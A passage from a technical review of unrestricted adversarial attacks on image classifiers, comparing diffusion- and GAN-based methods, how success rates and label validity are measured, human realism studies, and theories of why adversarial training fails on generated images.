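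AdvDiff can also adjust the starting noise. After generating an image, it computes the classifier's gradient on that image, adds a multiple of the gradient to the initial noise, and generates again. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses the same guided step and runs three rounds of 1,000 steps each. An earlier attack, AdvDiffuser, instead applies PGD perturbations to the unfinished image during sampling.

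A difficulty with all of this is that ordinary classifiers have never seen half-finished pictures full of noise, so their early gradients are a poor guide. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, give the classifier an estimate of the finished picture, which comes from solving the diffusion model's mixing equation for the clean image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\tilde n}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

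They also leave the classifier out of the first 300 of 1,000 time steps, when the picture is mostly noise.

### Editing a real photograph

The second kind of attack relies on DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model that adds no fresh noise. Each step combines the estimated clean image with the estimated noise in fixed proportions:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\tilde n$$

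Because the steps involve no randomness, a program can run them in reverse, from a photograph to a latent code that approximately reproduces it. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on DiffAttack, which reverses only the last part of the process, so much of the photograph's layout survives. DiffAttack next tunes one of the diffusion model's inputs until the model reconstructs the photograph closely. Then it alters the code to make the classifier fail, while a penalty keeps the regenerated picture close to the original.

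Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA) also starts from a photograph but allows larger changes to its content. According to *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), both methods apply the classifier's gradient in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.

An edited photograph may differ from the original by more than any pixel budget allows, but the original still determines most of what it shows. Only images generated from noise can be non-constrained in the AT-GAN sense. Even AdvDiff's images, which are generated from noise, fit the term loosely, because AdvDiff does not change the generator's weights, while AT-GAN retrains them.

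ScoreAdv can work either way. It starts from noise, but it can also copy the most important regions of a reference photograph into the picture at every step. Its ImageNet results evidently rely on this. Huang and Tang used 1,000 validation photographs and report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares each output with an original. For pixels between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10}(\text{root-mean-square pixel difference})$$

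ScoreAdv's average PSNR of 30.8 means that its pixel values typically differ from the original photograph's by about 7 on the 0-to-255 scale. A picture generated independently of the photograph could hardly match it that closely. The difference is still larger than the 4/255 that robust ImageNet classifiers are usually trained against. PGD's PSNR in the same comparison was 23.9, a difference of about 16, so the "unrestricted" ScoreAdv attack changed the photographs less than the conventional PGD attack.

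### Undefended ImageNet classifiers

Collins and colleagues compared several attacks with full access to an undefended ResNet-50. "Classifier guidance" is their version of AdvDiff, run on Stable Diffusion.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Starts from | Success | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photographs) | – | 5.3% | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| PGD | photograph | 99.4% | – | – |
| DiffAttack | photograph | 92.5% | 26.8 | 64.1 |
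| ACA | photograph | 78.8% | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Classifier guidance, random target | noise | 99.6% | 38.3 | 48.9 |
| Classifier guidance, similar target | noise | 99.9% | 38.5 | 50.2 |
| NatADiff, random target | noise | 96.9% | 26.0 | 66.5 |
| NatADiff, similar target | noise | 99.3% | 43.2 | 51.4 |

The quality scores of generated pictures are safer to compare with each other than with those of real photographs. The photographs have a worse FID here than some generated pictures, probably because there were only 1,000 photographs but 2,000 generated pictures per attack, and FID tends to rise as samples get smaller. Neither score measures which object a person would see, a question that human studies such as *SCOOTER* (2025) address.

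Huang and Tang obtained similar success rates on their own undefended ResNet-50: 97.6% for ScoreAdv, 92.1% for AdvDiff, 91.4% for AdvDiffuser and 87.0% for DiffAttack. ScoreAdv's FID was 44.9 and DiffAttack's was 48.6. PGD reached 94.4%, so an undefended network is too easy to fool to show which methods are stronger.

These rates count every misclassified picture. Collins and colleagues' program retries failed attempts with stronger guidance, so NatADiff's figures include successes from retries.

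NatADiff produces different images from plain classifier guidance. Collins and colleagues noticed that guiding a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier adds little more than a small perturbation to the picture the model would produce without guidance. This happens because a classifier without adversarial training has adversarial examples very close to almost any natural picture, and the guidance finds the nearest ones.

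They average the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image to get pictures that differ visibly, since averaging cancels much of the fine-grained perturbation. They also steer the diffusion model partly toward a description that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". This is a questionable way to make adversarial examples, because a picture that contains both a banana and a burger has two defensible labels, and a classifier that outputs "banana" is not clearly wrong.

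### Adversarially trained classifiers

If plain guidance mostly finds small perturbations, adversarial training should make it less effective. The closest test in the ScoreAdv paper uses an adversarially trained Inception-v3, which is associated with a 2017 competition and was not trained with PGD. ScoreAdv's success rate fell from 93.4% on the undefended Inception-v3 to 57.6% on the adversarially trained one. AdvDiff's rate fell from 91.4% to 56.1%, and the PGD attack's from 94.2% to 30.8%.

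The diffusion attacks kept much more of their success than PGD did. However, Huang and Tang do not make clear whether the attacks used the hardened model's gradients or only those of the undefended one. If they used only the undefended model's gradients, these are transfer results and do not measure how well the hardened model resists an attacker who has its parameters.

White-box success rates for images generated from noise against PGD-trained CIFAR-10 or ImageNet classifiers are hard to find. Collins and colleagues and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) attacked adversarially trained networks only by transfer, while Chen and colleagues used queries.

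The only usable measurements for edited images come from *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025). Its own attack blends the outputs of ten conventional attacks and isn't a generator, but the paper compares it with three diffusion-based attacks that have full access to robust models from RobustBench. DiffPGD and DiffAttack use trained diffusion models, while AdvAD uses the step-by-step diffusion procedure without a trained image generator. The table gives the results on 1,000 test images per dataset for Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet model from Salman and colleagues (2020).

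| Robust model | Attack | Success | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson | AutoAttack | 73.24% | 87.51 | 0.0264 | 53.05 | 2.17 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 97.27% | 95.25 | 0.0206 | 55.25 | 0.62 |
| | DiffPGD | 53.20% | 91.60 | 0.0165 | 54.20 | 4.80 |
| | DiffAttack | 73.60% | 82.90 | 0.0369 | 51.60 | 15.91 |
| | AdvAD | 61.30% | 83.50 | 0.0269 | 49.37 | 3.99 |
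| ImageNet, Salman | AutoAttack | 94.90% | 92.90 | 0.0757 | 21.78 | 2.22 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 98.50% | 97.75 | 0.0263 | 6.77 | 0.58 |
| | DiffPGD | 76.20% | 87.50 | 0.0892 | 45.60 | 10.40 |
| | DiffAttack | 92.50% | 89.17 | 0.0763 | 40.78 | 20.33 |
| | AdvAD | 89.20% | 71.30 | 0.1949 | 50.14 | 5.61 |

SSIM measures how well an edit preserves the original's brightness, contrast and structure, with 100 for an identical image. LPIPS measures the distance between the internal signals that the original and edited images produce in a neural network, so lower is better.

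The absolute success rates here are not comparable with RobustBench's. On RobustBench, Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassifies 26.29% of test images under AutoAttack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 73.24% here. This difference is too large to come from testing on a sample of 1,000 images. Nafi and colleagues tried several configurations of each competing attack and reported the best, so they probably allowed larger perturbations than the networks had trained against, though they do not state the limits used in training. A setup error is also possible.

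The rows can still be compared with each other, and they show no clear advantage for the diffusion attacks. On the CIFAR-10 network, DiffAttack succeeded about as often as AutoAttack but altered the images more by both SSIM and LPIPS. DiffPGD made smaller changes and succeeded much less often. On ImageNet, all three diffusion attacks had lower success rates than AutoAttack and worse image quality on every measure. DiffAttack had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on another robust CIFAR-10 network, by Cui and colleagues (82.80% against 78.42%), but its SSIM was again lower (81.36 against 86.88).

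The Carlini–Wagner attack is more damaging to the case for diffusion. This older method optimises each image separately and penalises the size of the perturbation without capping it. It fooled both networks in the table more often than any diffusion attack did, with higher SSIM, and ran much faster. Robust classifiers often fail once an attack may exceed the perturbation limit used in training, even if the attacker doesn't use a generative model.

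Nafi and colleagues left out undefended networks because existing attacks break them so easily. The nearest comparison for the ImageNet model comes from other papers. DiffAttack's rate on an undefended ResNet-50 was 92.5% in Collins and colleagues' tests and 87.0% in Huang and Tang's, compared with 92.50% on the robust model. The rates are similar, but they don't measure the effect of adversarial training on DiffAttack, because Collins and colleagues used its default settings, Nafi and colleagues chose the best of several, and the robust model probably mislabels many more unaltered photographs.

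### How hard the attacker can push

Huang and Tang varied guidance strength in attacks on an undefended ResNet-50. Stronger guidance fooled the classifier more often but made the images worse, and so did applying guidance over more of the denoising steps. An attacker can use weak guidance on an undefended network because a tiny change is enough, but a PGD-trained network resists most tiny changes. Attacking it therefore requires stronger guidance, which is likely to make the images worse.

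Researchers used classifier gradients to make diffusion models draw a chosen class before anyone used them for attacks. This normally requires a classifier trained on noisy images, which Collins and colleagues describe as a form of adversarial training. With such a classifier, guidance toward "church" produces a picture of a church. With an ordinary classifier, the picture tends to look like something else but still be classified as "church", which is what the attacker wants.

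A PGD-trained classifier should behave more like the first kind. Its gradients tend to point toward changes that people can recognise, so the attack formula is close to the standard one for generating images of the target class $y_a$. Guidance toward the intended label $y$, weighted by $w$, works against this, and the outcome depends on the balance between $w$ and $s$. With too little adversarial guidance, the image still shows $y$ and the classifier labels it correctly. With too much, the image shows $y_a$ and the classifier is again correct, but an evaluation that compares its prediction with the intended label counts the attack as a success. An attack on a robust classifier needs a setting between these two, and it is unclear how wide that range is.

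Some of this is visible even in models without adversarial training. ViT-H, a large vision transformer, was the hardest of Collins and colleagues' targets to fool by transfer. When NatADiff attacked it directly with random target labels, the success rate was 98.5%, but the Inception Score was only 15.3 and the FID was 88.0. With target labels similar to the true one, the Inception Score was 31.9 and the FID was 53.9. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to visible artefacts, which they say inflated the success rate.

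Chen and colleagues added guidance toward whichever wrong class the classifier currently ranked highest. At high strengths, this damaged the images, which began to show features of that class. The guidance came from what the diffusion model had learned about the class rather than from the classifier's gradient, so the result is only indirect evidence about robust classifiers.

### Computing time and the GAN results

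Diffusion attacks are slow because the model runs many times for each picture. ScoreAdv uses three rounds of 1,000 denoising steps, and each step needs two noise estimates and a gradient through the classifier. NatADiff uses 200 steps but repeats some of them to repair damage from the guidance. It takes about 103 seconds per picture on a high-end consumer graphics card, or more than 28 hours for 1,000 pictures. For 1,000 MNIST digits, the GAN latent search took minutes and AT-GAN took a fraction of a second, but those images are tiny and grey, so the methods differ in speed by less than these times suggest.

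The success rates are comparable only on undefended ImageNet classifiers. Guided diffusion fooled ResNet-50 about as often as the retrained BigGAN fooled ResNet-152. With similar targets, guided diffusion had an Inception Score of 38.5, compared with BigGAN's 12, which fits Dai and colleagues' claim that diffusion models tolerate steering better. However, the two Inception Scores aren't on the same scale, because the score depends on how many images are used to calculate it.

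AT-GAN attacked PGD-trained classifiers of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA images, while Nafi and colleagues attacked PGD-trained CIFAR and ImageNet models. Huang and Tang also used CelebA, but to fool face-recognition systems, which compare identities instead of labelling faces as female or male. These experiments therefore can't show whether a diffusion model would beat AT-GAN against the same robust classifier.

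## Whether a generated image still shows the class it was meant to show

A generated image has only an intended label, because there is no original image to take a label from. If the intended label is 1 but the generator draws a 7, a classifier that outputs "7" is right, but an automatic comparison with the intended label will count the image as a successful attack. Most of the success rates for AT-GAN and for diffusion models that start from noise were computed this way.

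### Counting the same thousand images

Suppose an attacker asks a generator for 1,000 pictures of a 1, then shows them all to the classifier and to people. These are invented results:

| People see | Classifier outputs | Images | Automatic count | Is the classifier wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | another digit | 760 | success | yes |
| another digit | the digit people see | 150 | success | no |
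| another digit | a third digit | 20 | success | yes |
| nothing readable | any digit except 1 | 20 | success | there is no right answer |
| 1 | 1 | 47 | failure | no |
| another digit | 1 | 3 | failure | yes |

The automatic count is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. People confirm the intended label on 760 images, which is 80% of those 950 and 76% of all 1,000. AT-GAN's published rates are the same kind of measure as the 95%, while those of Song and colleagues and of Dunn and colleagues are the same kind as the 80%. Most readers probably take "success rate" to mean the 76%.

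The share of unrestricted adversarial examples is 78.3%, slightly higher than 76%. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that the classifier labels differently from people, regardless of the class the generator was asked for, so the 20 images in the third row and the 3 in the last also count.

The classifier would make some of these mistakes even without the attack. Suppose the unmodified generator also made 1,000 pictures of a 1, the classifier gave 60 of them another label, and people confirmed that 40 of those 60 showed a 1. The attack accounts for 760 − 40 = 720 images, or 72%. The correction is small for an attack this strong, but it could be most of the result for a weak attack on a robust photograph classifier, which mislabels many ordinary pictures. Dunn and colleagues give no misclassification rate for their unmodified GAN, so readers can't make this correction for their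 attack.

### Why disagreement picks out the bad drawings

A generator can draw the right class almost every time and still have unreliable labels on the images that matter. Let $q$ be the share of its pictures that show the wrong class, and $e$ the share of its correct pictures that the classifier mislabels. Assume that the classifier never gives a wrongly drawn picture its intended label. Among the images on which the classifier and the intended label disagree, the share whose intended label is valid is

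$$\frac{(1-q)\,e}{(1-q)\,e + q}$$

With $q$ at 1% and $e$ at 2%, 66% of disagreements are classifier errors, which happens to be the figure Dunn and colleagues measured for untargeted misclassifications from their unmodified GAN. With $e$ at 0.2%, about the error rate they cite for the best MNIST classifiers, the share falls to 17%. As the classifier improves, a larger share of disagreements comes from generator errors. So it isn't enough to inspect a random sample of a generator's output and find that 99% of it looks right.

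An attack raises $e$, which is why agreement improved when Dunn and colleagues retrained their GAN. In the targeted version of the experiment, agreement rose from 58% to 80%.

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to side with the generator. A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. They consider a random linear map with $m$ inputs, $n$ outputs and weights no larger than $K$. If each input changes by at most $\epsilon$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average change in the outputs is at most

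$$\epsilon K m + 4\epsilon K \sqrt{\frac{m\,(m \log 2 + \log \frac{1}{\delta})}{n}}$$

The bound grows with the number of inputs, so it is much lower for the generator, which has fewer. They argue that if a small change to the code produces a disagreement, the classifier is more likely than the generator to be wrong.

This argument is weak. The weights of a trained network are not random and independent, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the extension to non-linear functions. Comparing two upper bounds also can't show that the classifier's output changes more than the generator's. Their results for the digit 1 are an exception, because people often saw something else in those images.

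Attacks that use diffusion models may produce images that no longer show the intended class. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, point out that an attacker who optimises through the whole denoising process is also searching for inputs on which the diffusion model itself fails, so it is hard to tell whether the result is an adversarial example for the classifier or for the generator. They blame this for an earlier attack, SD-NAE, drifting from its instructions. Their method runs the ordinary generation process alongside the attack and limits the $\ell_2$ distance between the two.

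AT-GAN also relies on distance. Wang and colleagues assume that every adversarial example has a harmless image close by, and prove that the attack generator's distribution converges to the original generator's as the largest distance between their outputs goes to zero. But in that limit each image is the same as the original generator's, and the classifier labels it as it did before. The theorem therefore gives the most assurance that an image still shows its intended class when the attack has no effect. A PGD-trained network resists small changes, so the attack has to make larger ones, for which the theorem gives less assurance.

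### Asking people what they see

Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers could choose any label, or "N/A" for pictures that did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote became the true label. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of majority votes matched the dataset's labels.

That check shows that the workers were paying attention, but ordinary digits are easy to read. All five workers agreed on only about half of the adversarial images, with the share varying by dataset. A majority vote hides this disagreement. If 60% of people would read an image as the intended digit, at least three of five independent workers will do so 68% of the time, and the image then counts as a full success even though 40% of people would see something else.

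Dunn and colleagues collected 100 judgements for each pair of intended and wrong labels. They admitted only workers with good records, set a minimum time per question and mixed in images with known labels. They also hid instructions to answer certain questions in a particular way, and rejected about 10% of the work for failing this check. Their 80% seems to be a share of single judgements. If so, a majority vote on the same images would probably have been higher, and the gap between the 80% and Song and colleagues' 88.8% may come partly from the voting rule.

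Neither protocol extends easily to ImageNet, because people cannot choose sensibly among a thousand labels, many of them for dog breeds. Song and colleagues avoided even CIFAR-10 because they considered its ten labels too ambiguous for their workers. Hu and colleagues propose judging success by broader categories taken from a taxonomy of labels. An attack would then succeed if the classifier mistook a lizard for a teapot, but not if it mistook one kind of lizard for another. Reported success rates would fall, and people would be able to judge whether an image still shows its intended category.

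### SCOOTER, a test of whether people notice

A person can recognise a lizard in a picture and also see that someone has tampered with it. Papers often run the two together under "realism" or "human evaluation". *SCOOTER* separates them in its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example $x'$ made from a photograph $x$:

1. Most people give $x'$ the same label as $x$.
2. The classifier, which was right about $x$, gives $x'$ a different label.
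3. People's average rating of how real $x'$ looks is within a tolerance $\Delta$ of their average for real images.

Song and colleagues' definition has no equivalent of the third condition, although it covers only images that look realistic. The SCOOTER definition excludes images generated from scratch because they have no original to compare with.

The experiment tested the third condition, using as its target an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues that is robust to changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. The team selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that this network classified correctly with high confidence. Each showed exactly one ImageNet object and had no visible edits such as watermarks. The team ran six white-box attacks on every photograph, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models.

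The results come from 346 participants (50 to 74 per attack) who had all passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful adversarial images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

| Attack | Method | Success | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
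| cAdv | recolours regions with a colourisation network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | recolours regions from a library of realistic colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

To test whether altered images pass as real, the team used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by more than a set margin. An ordinary significance test wouldn't work, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. An attack passes only if the data rule out both $D < -0.2$ and $D > 0.2$, where $D$ is the real images' mean rating minus the altered images' mean. The margin reflects how much the ratings of real photographs varied across 50 million simulated groups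 of 50 participants.

All six attacks failed the equivalence test because the data could not rule out $D > 0.2$. Failing the test does not by itself show that the gap is larger than 0.2. But the p-values for that half of the test were all 1.000 to three decimals, so the same test run in the opposite direction would have found very strong evidence of a gap that large. The smallest gap was 1.11 points on a scale that spans four points.

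AdvPP and ACA also made participants in those two experiments trust the real photographs less and take about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. A seventh attack, which the team made without access to the target, had almost the same rating as AdvPP (−0.52) but fooled the network on only 3.6% of images.

DiffAttack's 45.2% success rate is about half of the 92.50% that Nafi and colleagues reported against a robust ImageNet model from the same group. The SCOOTER team used default settings on photographs that were easy for the network to classify, while Nafi and colleagues reported the best of several settings. AdvPP's good rating comes from only the 241 images on which it worked, and those may have needed the least alteration.

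The larger gap in the evidence is that participants never said what the images showed. The team describes ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, with the main object drawn in an abstract way. People may well no longer give the original label to some of the images in ACA's 42.8%, but we can't tell how many from the data.

### Automated judges

One such human study costs about £215 per attack, so *SCOOTER* also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, on the same rating task. Rating a full set of 2,966 images with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs. It gave negative ratings to between 88.7% and 94.7% of the images from DiffAttack and the three colour attacks, but to only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. AdvPP's images averaged +0.50 from GPT-4o and −0.52 from people. GPT-4o can therefore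 reject crude alterations cheaply, but its positive ratings mean little, and it is least reliable on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot.

The standard image-quality scores did worse. On the Fréchet distance, a relative of FID, NCF came first with 147 and AdvPP last with 1,865, the reverse of the human ranking. The team concludes that such metrics cannot replace human judges. Part of the reversal is probably due to sample size, since NCF succeeded on more than 2,700 images and AdvPP on 241, and small samples tend to inflate this distance as they do FID. Among the other four attacks, those with fewer successful images also mostly had larger distances.

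Scores that compare each altered image with its own original avoid this problem, but they also did poorly. The team tested fifteen, including SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR, which comparisons of diffusion attacks rely on heavily. They measured how closely each score's ranking of the images matched people's ranking, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The most consistent score, TOPIQ, reached 0.46 on SemAdv but stayed below 0.3 on the other attacks and was slightly negative on cAdv. A small advantage in SSIM or LPIPS is therefore poor evidence that people would notice one attack less than another.

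GPT-4o judged only whether images looked modified. A model used to check the label can also be fooled by the same image as the target classifier. It would then reject valid adversarial examples and undercount the attack's successes. If the attacker optimises images to pass the check, the model can instead accept images that no longer show the intended class. Song and colleagues' latent search optimised against the GAN's auxiliary classifier in this way on SVHN and CelebA, so that classifier's output could not serve as independent evidence of the label.

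### Does an attack have to pass as unaltered?

One reason to require it is that some attackers have to get past a person. A moderator who reviews flagged uploads may stop a photograph of a bright red lizard, whatever label the classifier gives it. The requirement also keeps the term from covering every badly degraded picture. NCF's 92.2% against a robust network is less impressive because people rated its images the most obviously modified of all six attacks.

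However, many classifiers run with nobody watching, and a person who sees the image usually has no original to compare it with. The SCOOTER participants knew that some images had been modified and were looking for the changes, so they probably noticed more than a casual viewer would. Graffiti on a stop sign is visible, but a car that misreads the sign is still in danger. Dunn and colleagues therefore count any recognisable image as adversarial, whether or not it is realistic.

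Their own generated digits would do badly under the stricter rule. When people saw a generated digit beside a real one, they took the generated one for real 24% of the time. If they couldn't tell the two apart, the rate would be 50%. Song and colleagues' generated digits did about as badly in the same kind of test.

A classifier's output can't be counted as a mistake unless the image's label is valid, so every success rate for generated images depends on valid labels. How unaltered an image must look depends on who will see it, so a paper can report appearance separately for readers to apply to their own case. A single "realism" score can't meet either need, because a perfectly realistic 7 is still wrong if the generator was asked for a 1.

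## Why resistance to small perturbations does not extend to generated images

People gave the intended label to 85% of the digits that Song and colleagues made against Mądry's PGD-trained network, so the network really was wrong about most of them. PGD had fooled the same network on only about a tenth of test images. Distance from the training images can't by itself explain why generated errors are so easy to find. Adversarial training lowers the loss close to those images without guaranteeing anything further away, but the network still labels more than 98% of ordinary test digits correctly, and those are further away too. Researchers have proposed that errors exist among natural-looking images, that robust networks ignore changes people can see, and that attack generators learn a fuller range of adversarial examples than PGD does.

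### Images outside the trained region

Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget covers a small box around each training image. The ten digits that Dunn and colleagues checked against the training set lay well outside these boxes, but how far outside depends on the measure of distance:

| Measure of distance | Closest training image | Typical perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that differ at all | 508 of 784 | under 40 |
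| Sum of all differences ($\ell_1$) | 22.8 | under 5 |
| Straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) | 3.28 | about 1.5 |
| Largest difference in one pixel ($\ell_\infty$) | 0.838 | about 0.1 |

The generated digits are eight times as far away as a typical perturbation in $\ell_\infty$, but only about twice as far in $\ell_2$. At Mądry's MNIST budget of 0.3, a perturbation of every pixel can have an $\ell_2$ length of 8.4, much more than the generated digits' 3.28. A generated digit may therefore be closer to a training image in $\ell_2$ than a perturbed image the network was trained to resist. PGD spreads a moderate change over almost every pixel, while a new digit differs faintly in most pixels and very strongly where a stroke has moved.

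Dunn and colleagues chose digits that looked similar to the training set, which probably makes the distances smaller than average. A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out ordinary test digits. Those can also be far from the training images in $\ell_\infty$, yet robust networks classify them correctly. Distance explains why adversarial training gives no protection against generated images, but not why the network misclassifies them.

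Song and colleagues describe both small perturbations and generated images as cases of covariate shift, which means that the inputs come from a different distribution than the training data while the correct label for each input stays the same. Ordinary training guarantees good performance only on the training distribution. Covariate shift is an accurate description but doesn't predict much, since it would fit almost any failure on unusual inputs.

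Nafi and colleagues' tests of the Carlini–Wagner attack are better evidence that distance matters. The attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, and it fooled robust networks without a generator. Perturbations outside the range used in training are evidently enough to fool a network when the attacker can also use gradients to search for them.

### Errors among natural-looking images

Most grids of pixel values look like static. Researchers often picture realistic images as a manifold, a thin curved surface inside the space of all possible images. An image of a digit has 784 pixel values, but far fewer properties, such as slant, size and stroke thickness, account for most of the variation between digits. Moving along the surface changes these properties and gives another believable digit, while moving off it adds patterns that handwriting would not produce.

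An early hypothesis held that adversarial examples lie just off the manifold, where the classifier has had no training data. If that were the only place to find them, a generator that stayed on the manifold would be harmless. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, tested this. (They are a different group from the one behind AdvGAN.) They converted each image $x$ into a latent code $I(x)$, then used PGD to change the code instead of the pixels:

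$$\max_{\|z' - I(x)\| \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, G(z', y),\, y)$$

The generator receives the correct label $y$, which is meant to keep the picture in its class. These are the accuracies of networks with ordinary and PGD training:

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | PGD on pixels | PGD on the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
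| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

PGD training raised accuracy by 39 to 92 points under the pixel attack, but by only 5 to 7 points under the latent attack. This is the clearest evidence that robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to latent attacks are largely separate. The evidence also covers larger photographs, unlike the early GAN attacks on robust networks.

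The table doesn't show that latent attacks are stronger in general, and the pixel attack was more effective against the ordinary MNIST network. Changes to latent codes and changes to pixels have no common unit, and Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets (1 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet) by looking at the quality of the resulting images.

The generated images may also not lie on the true manifold of photographs. Nobody knows that manifold, so the generator has to approximate it. Where the generator produces poor images, the attack may be exploiting the generator's faults. If an image no longer shows its intended class, a correct answer from the classifier appears in the table as an error.

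Xiao and colleagues therefore tried a second approximation that needs no generator. For each class, they found the directions in which training images vary most and least, then restricted PGD to one group or the other. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, attacks along the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the 500 directions of least variation. Natural variation was therefore at least as useful to an attacker on this network.

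The corresponding result for an adversarially trained network is unreliable. The paper reports 58.74% accuracy for the directions of least variation and 66.43% for those of greatest variation, but its conclusion requires the opposite order. Both figures are also below the 73.22% reported for PGD with no restriction on direction. A restricted attack can't beat a thorough unrestricted one at the same budget, so either the budgets differed, the unrestricted attack was too weak, or some of the numbers are wrong.

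### Why PGD training neglects these errors

Xiao and colleagues also studied synthetic data made of Gaussian clusters, for which the manifold is known exactly. They prove that adversarial training on this data concentrates on off-manifold directions, because it trains on the changes that raise the loss most, and off-manifold changes raise it more than on-manifold ones.

An invented example with two features shows how this can happen. The first feature averages $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two features are equally informative, but the second varies so little that a small change to it produces values that real data rarely take.

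The best linear classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and $0.1/0.01 = 10$. An $\ell_2$ attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it changes the second feature ten times as much as the first. If the classifier maximises its accuracy under attack, with a budget of 0.05, this ratio falls only to about five to one. Most of the training effort still goes into resisting changes that would seldom occur in the data.

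If no perturbation of size $\epsilon$ changes the network's answer, then no natural-looking perturbation of that size does either, so PGD training doesn't overlook natural changes inside the budget. The errors that a generator finds on well-protected images must therefore be more than $\epsilon$ away from those images. This makes the distance explanation and the on-manifold explanation compatible, because there are still natural images that the network can get wrong beyond the point where the protection ends.

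An error on an image that could have appeared in the test set is an ordinary test error that someone found by searching. On this view, better generalisation should make such errors rarer, and training on them should improve accuracy on unaltered images. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that such training does help, but their own results were mixed. Training on latent examples raised their networks' clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.72% to 78.10% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.80% to 78.93%. The size of the CIFAR-10 drop suggests that many of the generated training images did not represent real photographs well.

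### How small steps in a latent code add up

Song and colleagues explain why the search can find these errors with the same argument that Goodfellow and colleagues used for the altered panda. Suppose a classifier has two labels and chooses between them by a score $s$. They assume an ideal generator, which draws the right class for every code, and a classifier that labels the starting picture correctly. They also assume that the score is roughly a weighted sum of the $m$ numbers in the code:

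$$s(G(z, y)) \approx w_g \cdot z + b$$

Moving each of the $m$ input numbers by $\epsilon$, in whichever direction lowers the correct label's score, reduces that score by about $\epsilon a m$, where $a$ is the average size of the weights. With 100 numbers, steps of 0.1 and an average weight size of 0.5, the score falls by about 5. Random steps of the same size would partly cancel and typically shift the score by only about 0.5.

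The argument doesn't mention adversarial training, so it needs one more step to explain why such training fails to help. By the chain rule, the weights on the code are

$$w_g = M^\top w$$

where $w$ holds the slopes of the score with respect to the pixels, and $M$ records how much each pixel changes for a small change in each number of the code. PGD training limits the effect of pixel changes up to the budget. It places no limit on $M$, which belongs to the generator. If one number in the code controls the slant of a digit, changing it by 0.2 might move a stroke sideways by a pixel. Some pixels would then go from black to white, more than three times the 0.3 budget, although the step in the code was small.

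The weak point is the assumption that the generator is approximately linear. A generator has to be nonlinear to draw different digits, so a linear approximation may hold only for very short steps. The experiments don't show how short the successful steps were. Song and colleagues penalised steps beyond a threshold, set between 0.001 and 0.1 depending on the dataset, but did not forbid them.

### A bound that holds for every classifier

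Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, dropped the assumption of linearity and proved a limit that applies to any classifier, however its developers trained it. They assume that each image comes from a generator whose code is a vector of independent bell-curve random numbers. Let $r_Z$ be the shortest step in the code that changes the classifier's answer. If no label covers more than half of the images, then

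$$\Pr[r_Z \le \eta] \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/2}$$

For $\eta = 2$, the right-hand side is 83%. A code of 100 such numbers has a typical length of 10, so for at least 83% of images, a step of one fifth of that length is enough to change the label.

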